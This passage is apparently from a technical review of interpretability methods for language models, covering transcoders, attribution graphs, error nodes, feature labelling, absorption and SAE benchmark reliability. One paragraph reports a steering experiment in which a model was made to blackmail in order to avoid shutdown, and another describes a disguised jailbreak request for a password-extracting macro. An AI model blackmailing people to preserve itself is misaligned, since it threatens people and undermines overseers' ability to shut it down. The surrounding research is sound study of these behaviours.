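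They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, using transcoders published by others. With the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all contributions to the most likely output came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, contributions accumulated evenly from layer to layer.

One would expect both patterns if CLTs skip steps, but also if they only merge repeated features, as their designers intended. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to block the connection between two layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only strengthens an existing feature, and fail if that layer turns one feature into another.

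Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a standard text that accompanies free software, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, two groups of features combine to produce this word. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling", while the other promotes present-tense verbs and is active in lists of them. The model thus seems to use general grammar and add some memorised details.

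The grammar features are also active outside the licence. The researchers generated 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected place in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Steering the features negatively made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence, the same intervention shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

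The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT's graph, where the features for "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify particular words or are active on almost any text. Someone who read only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the sentence.

The steering results are good evidence that the grammar features affect the model's output, so the CLT's graph probably leaves out something real. The results don't establish that the rest of the per-layer graph is correct, and the researchers accept that per-layer transcoders might have added some intermediate structure that the model doesn't have. One reader thought this CLT might just have happened to miss one feature. The researchers replied that the loss function systematically encourages such omissions. A single prompt isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right,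 and the researchers said they were working on more cases.

Their preferred remedy is to penalise a feature's decoders separately for each layer, so that the penalty is larger when a feature writes to more layers. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen3 models saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers, and found training harder to tune. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed to train CLTs. The post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes an approach in which each feature can depend on only a few earlier features. Its early results are moderately encouraging because the features and their connections often make sense, but such connections can still differ from the model's own.

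### Checking against a known circuit

GPT-2 small provides a test case between toy models and unknown circuits, because its mechanism for one task is partly known. To continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" correctly, the model has to choose a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests whether a CLT finds the same mechanism. The researchers trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, and its replacement model predicted the same token as GPT-2 59% of the time. They picked the most influential features from the graph for the starting year 1711, then ran the prompt with about 100 starting years and recorded how strongly each feature promoted each possible answer.

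The features were clearly relevant to the task, but they divided it up differently from the neurons:

- The feature with the strongest edge to the answer 18 promotes years after 12, and especially after 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It promotes 62 even if the war began in 1790.
- Another feature is active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and mainly promotes years from 10 to 30.
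- A third is active only for the starting year 11.
- One fairly influential feature works against the task, promoting small numbers and suppressing large ones.

A feature for even and odd numbers was less expected. It promotes even answers after an odd starting year, and in ordinary text it is active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

The narrow features resemble the lookup-table features for addition. Many of them together could still implement a correct comparison, so the fact that the computation is split differently doesn't prove that the CLT is unfaithful. The choice of features may explain part of the difference, because Goodfire selected them from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined many prompts. The measurement also treats each feature in isolation and was designed for neurons, which write to only one layer.

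The CLT found relevant parts of the mechanism with much less manual work than the original study required. But Goodfire compared only what the features promote at the last token. Interventions would be needed to determine whether GPT-2 combines these features the way the graph shows.

### Changing the mechanism on purpose

Another way to test a CLT is to change the original model and see whether the graph reflects the change. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) edited individual facts in the weights of Gemma 2 2B, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The study used the same CLT, trained on the unedited model, to trace the model before and after each edit.

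The replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about similar, unedited facts. The error nodes therefore grew where the model now did something that the CLT had never learned. The completeness score fell by only about 0.06, so a researcher who relied on it could easily have missed the change.

This is reassuring about one kind of failure, in which the features can't reproduce the new activations. But error nodes don't reveal the failures in the toy models, where a transcoder reproduces the activations perfectly by the wrong steps. The CLT for the XOR formula, for example, would get a perfect replacement score.

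Friedman and Song also tested features from the graphs by changing them in the unedited model, on up to 24 edits. They ranked features by how much the edit had changed their activation and their influence, and compared the top 5% with an equal number chosen by influence alone. Changing a single feature rarely had much effect, but changing a group did. The two groups were about equally good at suppressing the old answer. The top 5% lowered its logit by 42.4 relative to the average logit, and the features chosen by influence alone lowered it by 41.3. The top 5% were better at promoting the new answer, raising its logit by 10.0, compared with 5.9 for the features chosen by influence alone.

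Influence scores can therefore identify groups of features that have large effects in the real model, consistent with the earlier tests on the 18-layer model. But Friedman and Song, like Ameisen and colleagues, reported results for each group at its most effective strength and layer range, so their results are better evidence of which features matter than of how much they matter.

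## What does a trace of one prompt leave out?

An attribution graph could be incomplete even if every step it shows matches the original model. Its error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. The graph shows only active features, although the model's answer may depend on a feature that other features switched off. It also covers a single prompt, while researchers usually want to know how the model handles a kind of task.

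### How much the errors hide

Errors can account for a large share of the influence on the output. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", they account for 39% of that influence in the CLT graph and 63% in the per-layer graph.

On some prompts, errors obscure most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues describe an attempted jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training. The user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for an office macro that finds and extracts passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and random capital letters. Haiku refuses. The graph shows refusal features where the reply begins, but almost all the nodes at the disguised words are errors, so the researchers could not trace what had activated those features. The CLT probably predicts the model's activations badly here because the prompt is so unlike ordinary text.

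The problem extends beyond disguised text. In their joint study, Lindsey, Nanda and colleagues report that in many cases a graph contains too many errors for researchers to trace the important circuits.

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. The failures include every cause, frozen attention among them, so we can't tell from this estimate how often errors alone are to blame. Even in the successful cases, the researchers think they described only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When a graph works, an experienced reader can sometimes spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting the interventions needed to test it.

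### What the errors contain

The SAE circuits of Marks and colleagues stopped working without the errors in the residual stream, so the errors are more than noise. Shi and colleagues point out that removing the errors in attention and MLP outputs did less damage. If the errors consisted only of features that the dictionary had not yet learned, larger dictionaries would eventually eliminate them.

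Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested this idea in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. If an activation contains three features at right angles, $x = (f_1, f_2, f_3)$, and an SAE has learned only the first two, its error is $(0, 0, f_3)$, which a fixed matrix can compute from $x$. A linear function of the activation should therefore predict most of any error made up of missing features.

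The researchers fitted the best such formula on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for larger SAEs, which makes sense if they had learned some of the missing features. But for a given number of active features, the part of the error that the formula could not predict was about the same in larger SAEs in the middle layers of the Gemma models, and somewhat smaller in other layers.

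This nonlinear error seems to contain fewer missing features than the linear part. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on it, the SAE left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. Its features were also slightly harder to interpret, though both differences are small. Both parts of the error still matter, since adding either one back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

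A weak encoder could also cause nonlinear error. To check this, the researchers kept the learned directions and searched for better activations. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. So neither a larger dictionary nor a better encoder seems likely to remove all of the error. The researchers had more success predicting the error from the SAE outputs of earlier parts of the model, which explained up to about 10% of the total. In a graph, these predictions would give error nodes some inputs. All these results concern SAEs, and transcoder errors may differ.

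Larger SAEs also tend to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, and the choice of training text may be one reason. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that training can leave a feature in the error if that feature varies widely enough while the existing dictionary features are inactive. In experiments, when SAEs trained on web text were applied to code, their errors contained structure that the SAEs could usefully have captured. The clearest cases involved features that responded to whitespace in code but to formatting or individual bytes in web text.

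### Features that stayed inactive

Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because features for known names suppress its "can't answer" features. An ordinary graph would leave out this suppression because an edge's weight is proportional to its source's activation, so an inactive feature has no outgoing edges and no influence score. For the same reason, a graph of a confident false answer omits the features that would have made the model decline.

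Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives $+3$ from features for a conversation with the assistant and $-4$ from features for known names. When a prompt contains a known name, the feature's total input is $-1$, so it is inactive and the prompt's graph omits it, even though its suppression matters for the answer. If the name is unknown, the $-4$ disappears, the feature has an activation of 3, and the graph includes it.

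Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph and compute its incoming edges, but they have to know which of the millions of inactive features to add. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about the unknown "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. The "can't answer" features were active for Batkin, so the researchers could then examine what had suppressed them for Jordan.

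This comparison works only if the two prompts differ in the right way. Changing the name reveals features that depend on whether the name is familiar, while asking which instrument Jordan plays would reveal others. Researchers therefore need some idea of what mattered before they choose the pair, whereas an ordinary graph can reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought of. Lindsey, Nanda and colleagues say that finding the important suppressive edges is one of the method's open problems.

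Even a well-chosen pair of prompts leaves many candidate features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the SAE method of Marks and colleagues to Gemma 2 2B, using 425,984 features across 26 layers. Only features whose activation differs between the two prompts get a nonzero score. About 10,700 to 31,100 features per example do, or 3 to 7% of the total, and researchers still have to rank these by their estimated effect on the output.

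Ameisen and colleagues also suggest a search that needs no second prompt. Researchers would remove active features one at a time and record which inactive features turn on. But this could miss a feature that several others suppress at once. If "known answer" features contributed another $-4$ in the example above, the total input would be $-5$. Removing either source of inhibition would raise it only to $-1$, so the "can't answer" feature would stay inactive.

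### One run or a general method?

Lindsey, Nanda and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Similarly, a graph of how the model links Dallas to Austin doesn't show how it stores facts in general. The helix account of addition came from comparing many sums, and no single graph would have revealed it.

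Graphs from many prompts are hard to merge because different features may carry out the same step on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the CLT grew. Shared features are evidence of a shared mechanism, but two prompts may use the same mechanism even if their graphs have no features in common. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of generalisation they found as a lower bound.

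### Connections that don't depend on the prompt

Researchers can also look for a general description in the virtual weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. For a CLT, the virtual weight from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t ,$$

where the vectors $d_s^{\,\ell}$ are the source's decoders for the layers before the target, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder. The virtual weight leaves out paths through attention heads, whose strength depends on where the heads attend, and paths through other features.

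For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the connections among them made sense. Connections among all features are harder to interpret. In the 18-layer model, the researchers listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Some led to related features, including one for ultimate frisbee, but many led to features with no clear connection to games.

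The likely reason is interference, which arises because the features' directions overlap. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, positive or negative. But if we compare one direction with ten million random others, the highest similarity is likely to be about 0.16. A feature's largest virtual weights can therefore include accidental ones. An accidental weight does no harm if the two features it connects are never active together, because the connection then carries nothing.

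To see how common such weights are, the researchers sampled 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens. A significant proportion of the positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile connected features that were never active together. They consider this only suggestive evidence of interference, because those tokens may not have included the rare texts where the connections matter.

A graph for one prompt includes only active features. This keeps out most connections that are never used, but it also hides suppressed features.

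### Correcting for features that are never active together

To filter virtual weights without choosing a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues multiply them by a measure of how often the features are active together. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st} .$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and the target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active.

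Suppose a target feature for game names is active on only two tokens in a sample, with activations 4 and 1. If a "chess" feature has activations 3 and 1 on those tokens, its weighted average is $(4 \times 3 + 1 \times 1)/(4 + 1) = 2.6$. The table compares the chess feature with two other invented features.

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
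| "chess" | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| "tax law", never active with the target | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "not about games", switches the target off | −2 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly ranks "chess" above "tax law", although the virtual weight for "chess" is only a quarter as large. But it gives zero to the third feature, which has a real effect. A feature that always switches its target off is never active at the same time as the target, so TWERA treats complete suppression the same as interference.

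Sorting by TWERA made the connections of the real game-name feature easier to interpret. It kept the ultimate frisbee feature and filtered out many unrelated ones. However, some extremely small virtual weights got high TWERA values because their features were often active together. A high value can therefore reflect how often two features occur in the same texts more than how strongly one affects the other.

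### Measuring interference in a small model

Features that never activate together in a sample are only indirect evidence of interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) measured the effects of individual weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They represented the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and expanded the model into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They also included the transcoder's error, so the expanded model gave the same outputs as the original.

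They scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to output token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the source's activation and $p_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$. If $s = 1$, a weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0002, while a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.125. The larger weight hardly matters because the rest of the model makes its token so unlikely.

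A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when researchers remove the weight. A negative value means the model predicts better without the weight. Turner and colleagues count a weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has read as far as "IN" and must predict "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly learned feature can't explain the weight. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations.

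The model still gets the word right because its different paths make different errors. The direct path from the input most strongly promotes "Mrs", the attention path promotes "ely" and the MLP path promotes "ATION". Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three.

The new scores also handle inhibition better than TWERA. To score a weight that leads into a feature, Turner and colleagues compare the feature's activation with and without the weight. In the "can't answer" example, removing the $-4$ would raise the activation from 0 to 3, so the inhibitory weight would count.

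This was useful for a feature that is strongly active only at line breaks, mostly in repeated blocks of code. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, which make it look like it tracks position, but input through attention nearly cancels them. Effectiveness instead highlights negative weights from other whitespace tokens. These weights keep the feature from responding strongly to other whitespace in code, where attention provides similar input to what it provides at line breaks.

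Large weights aren't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights to the output were helpful. Across the whole model, though, both helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were helpful, and in every family of weights the top one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness, so the effectiveness score can't fully separate them.

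Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the trained model's loss is about 4.9 nats lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

But the remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half had positive average helpfulness, though some of these values were too small to distinguish from zero. Only 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights for a one-layer model.

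The exact proportions may not carry over to larger models, because this model was tiny, its loss was still falling when training stopped, and some of the transcoder's features were polysemantic. Measuring helpfulness also takes too much compute on frontier models, so researchers studying them need approximations such as TWERA. Turner and colleagues expect better units to help more than better scores. For example, grouping tokens by language or part of speech might let a few connections describe what now takes many weights.

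## Do feature labels say what the features do?

An attribution graph contains numbered features and the edges between them. A person or a language model gives each feature a name, such as "Texas" or "say a capital", based on evidence about it. If a name is wrong, an explanation that uses it is wrong too, even if the graph matches the model perfectly.

### How features get their labels

To label a feature, researchers usually start with the passages on which it is most active. They also look at the tokens it promotes, which they find by multiplying the feature's output direction by the unembedding matrix. There are far too many features to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels.

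*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure for labeling features and scoring the labels. GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description as the label. A separate copy of the model then gets 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, and uses the label to predict which ones do. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score about 0.5.

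A feature's label depends on which model writes it. The website Neuronpedia lists two descriptions of one GPT-2 feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "phrases related to actions taking place at specific points in time", and GPT-4o-mini described it as occurrences of the word "during".

Even a perfect score would show only that the label predicts when the feature is active, because the procedure never changes the feature to see how the output changes. The tokens a feature promotes are closer to a measure of its causal effect, but they cover only its direct path to the output. A feature in a middle layer may act mostly through later features.

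People make similar mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues found from the operand plots for addition that some of their first labels were wrong. For example, they had labeled the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 as a "sum ends in 5" feature because of what came next in the text samples.

### Two features for "green"

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic described two CLT features, A and B, that look alike by the usual evidence. Both are active on the same token of the prompt "What is the color of grass?", both promote words for green, and both are most active in code that mentions the color. Inhibiting feature B changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting feature A had no effect.

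The features that A and B feed explain the difference. The researchers ranked these by TWERA, which weights connections by how often two features are active together. Feature A feeds features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes, such as #6dbe5b, while feature B feeds features for naming colors, including one that promotes the word "green". If this is right, feature A should matter when the answer is a hex code. When asked for the hex value of green, the model answered 00FF00, and inhibiting feature A changed this to 0000FF, which is blue.

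To test whether such connections help more generally, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means that the model always ranked the right feature first, and a random order would score 0.5 on average.

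| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| the same texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| the same texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| all three | 0.355 |

With the usual evidence, Opus was barely better than chance. The downstream features helped only a little, since a score of 0.355 corresponds to an average rank of 2.4 in a group of five, where guessing would give 3. The sample was small, at ten groups. The researchers also chose features that are hard to tell apart, so labels probably do better on ordinary features. The team presents the work as preliminary.

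The distinction can matter for safety research. The same team tested several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Haiku usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features for discussing it. Strengthening that one feature made the model blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect.

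### Coffee and coffins

Sometimes the label doesn't even fit the texts on which the feature is active. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's 2024 experiments on labelling and steering SAE features, using Llama 3.1 8B instead of Claude. They used public SAEs for the residual stream after each of the model's 32 layers, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels.

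The basic results held up. One feature in layer 18 was active on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. But other labels were misleading.

| Label | When the feature is active |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" (layer 29) | on the letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| the word "Morocco" and related concepts | on the letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
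| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | after "cup of" or "drank", even before "poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
| mentions of climate change and its impacts | on 97% of all tokens |

In the coffin case, the feature's effect fit the texts that activated it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". So the label was wrong, but a careful reader of the activations could have corrected it. Careful reading would not have helped with the green features, whose activations looked alike.

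Labels were also poor at distinguishing similar features. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label and measured how active all five features were on each set of terms. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five sets. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words and had different effects when steered.

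The effect of steering also depended on its strength. When the researchers strengthened a tennis feature moderately, the model's stated favorite sport changed from baseball to soccer. It mentioned tennis only when they doubled the strength. These examples were selected, so they show that labels can fail in several ways but not how often they do. The researchers argue that even a few easily found failures are a cause for concern in safety-critical uses.

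### Splitting and absorption

Some labels fail because the feature is narrower than its name suggests. Larger dictionaries tend to divide a broad feature into several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Ronge and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, where one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in a larger dictionary and eleven in the largest.

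Splitting a concept across several features can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found one Gemma 2 2B feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wants a feature for both can combine them. Combining features is harder if nobody knows how many the concept is split into. No feature in Haiku's CLT was active on all twelve "during" prompts, so a "say 'during'" label would be too broad for any single feature.

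Absorption is more serious, because it leaves gaps in a feature that otherwise seems to fit its label. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for words that start with S is active on most such words but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" is active instead, and its output includes some of the "starts with S" direction. That component is about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

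To confirm that the model used this component, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the word's first letter. Removing the "short" feature affected the answer much more than removing any other feature. After they deleted the "starts with S" direction from the feature's output, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why SAEs learn such features. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for whatever else is specific to "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then $p + c$. There are two ways to rebuild it:

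- With clean features for $p$ and $c$, both have activation 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$.
- With a single feature in the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, the activation is $\sqrt2$, and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$.

The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favors the single feature. The "starts with S" feature must then be inactive on "short". This is possible if its encoder direction is $p - c$, which gives 1 for an activation of $p$ and 0 for $p + c$.

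Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a toy model with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Absorption appeared when one feature could occur only with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models, including hundreds of public ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not get rid of it.

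Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by training nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. Each smaller dictionary is part of the larger ones but must also reconstruct the activation on its own. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" feature but no "short" feature. If the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary's reconstruction lacks the direction $p$ and its error increases. Training therefore discourages gaps in broad features, but it doesn't guarantee that the SAE learns the features the model uses.

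### When can an SAE find the true features?

No one knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 directions active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and the right sparsity, and counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned feature was above 0.8.

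When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so an SAE can solve the problem. Yet a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens instead of at each token, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions while explaining about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43%. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common directions. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

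This test is not entirely fair to Matryoshka SAEs, because the directions occurred independently, with no hierarchy that could lead to absorption. TopK's advantage also did not hold on real activations.

Mathematical results help explain when recovery works. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution for an SAE if they are extremely sparse, the dictionary has room for all of them, and no two of their directions have a positive overlap. Extreme sparsity helps because almost no activation then contains more than one feature. As the example with three directions in a plane showed, a simple encoder that is right when one feature is active can be wrong when two are.

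*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a more constructive result. It defines a statistical model of how activations arise from features, and presents a training algorithm, based on adjusting the SAE's biases, that provably recovers all the features under that model, even when there are more features than dimensions. However, such proofs are useful only to the extent that their assumptions hold in practice. SAEs for real language models typically have tens or hundreds of active features per token, rather than one, and their features often form hierarchies.

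### Random features that score well

Researchers rely on indirect tests for real activations, and Korznikov and colleagues asked whether partly random SAEs could pass them. They trained ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions. The first kept the decoder directions at their random starting values. The second let them change but kept their cosine similarity to those values at 0.8 or above. The third kept the encoder directions random.

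The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a property of a text, such as its language. Guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether researchers can use the features to change one fact without changing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

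| | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic labels also scored 0.88 for the SAE whose decoder stayed close to its starting values, nearly as high as the 0.90 for the fully trained one. A high label score therefore doesn't show that training found a meaningful direction. The probing results arise partly because, with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any property by chance.

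The results are less damaging than they first appear. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the decoder that stayed "close to random" could still learn a great deal. Raising the limit to 0.95 still allowed a similarity of about 0.31 to a learned direction. The versions with a fully random decoder or encoder are stricter tests, although the other half of the SAE was still trained in each. They did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

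Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. They suggest that anyone who proposes a new SAE design should show that it clearly beats these baselines.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

A small gap between the scores of trained and random versions means little if the test can't tell good SAEs from bad ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests. It repeated each test with different random seeds, tracked scores during SAE training, and compared scores with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data.

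Two tests of SAEs proved very unreliable. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms recognition of other categories less. Spurious correlation removal checks whether deleting features can remove a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. With 500 features removed, both tests gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, even at its standard setting of 10 features.

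Probing did better, and on artificial data its scores had rank correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. The most reliable version uses 113 datasets. In the older version, which uses five, two SAEs probed with a single feature and tested once each had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. In the table above, the fully trained SAE beats the one with a random decoder by 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which helps, but the test may still be too imprecise to detect a real difference in quality.

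Chanin also trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in their number of nested dictionaries, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures differed reliably between the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Researchers who compare similar designs with a single run may therefore judge one better by chance, which makes it hard to tell whether attempts to fix splitting and absorption are working.

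### Reasoning or the word "wait"?

A label about an abstract ability needs more evidence than one about a topic, because the feature may instead respond to words that usually accompany the ability. Researchers often look for "reasoning" features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with those on ordinary text, but these solutions also contain many phrases like "wait" and "let's break down".

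In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features chosen this way in six open models. They took the 100 strongest candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. This significantly increased the activation of 45 to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination, though some of these increases were small. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, the effect was large for 23 to 66% of the candidates.

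Gemini 3 Pro searched for counterexamples for 248 supposed reasoning features that did not respond to inserted words. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature, and reworded reasoning passages to make the feature inactive. For instance, "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise" could activate a supposed reasoning feature. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

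Sparsity may again be part of the cause. Suppose reasoning produces a signal of strength 1 along the direction for "wait". It also produces a varied signal of the same total length, spread evenly over 100 other directions with strength 0.1 in each. If the sparsity penalty lowers every activation by 0.2 and sets negative results to zero, the "wait" feature keeps an activation of 0.8 and the other 100 fall to zero.

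These criteria are strict. A feature fails if rewording a passage can stop it from activating, which would rule out a feature for one particular style of reasoning. Ma and colleagues also accept that a model may represent reasoning through many features together. Their results are strong evidence against labelling single features "reasoning" on the basis of such comparisons, but they don't show that the models fail to represent reasoning internally.

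### A better way to choose features

Defenders of SAEs argue that researchers have sometimes blamed the features for failures caused by poor labels and poor selection. SAEs had done worse than simple methods on AxBench, a steering benchmark. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to help choose and label the features, and SAEs then came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights. Even when they used only the interpretability-based parts of their method, the selected features often caused the behaviour their labels described.

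This is a good reply to the claim that SAE features can't control a model, but a weaker defence of using SAEs for discovery, because supervision requires researchers to know which concept they are looking for. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering, although sparsity keeps attribution graphs readable.

### What carries over to transcoders

The trouble with labels affects traced circuits, since the green features came from a CLT. Splitting also affects them, as the "during" prompts show, and researchers work around it by grouping features into supernodes. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that splitting was rare among features of Gemma Scope transcoders that match single neurons. In one exception, two features matched the same neuron but responded most strongly at slightly different values. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that such features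 may mark points along a curve, like the character-count features in Haiku.

The direct evidence for absorption comes from SAEs, but transcoder training should favor it for much the same reason. The calculation for "short" depends only on the sparsity penalty and which directions occur together, so it also applies if $p + c$ is part of an MLP's output. A trace for "short" could then lack a "starts with S" feature, and the error nodes would not reveal the omission because the reconstruction is perfect.

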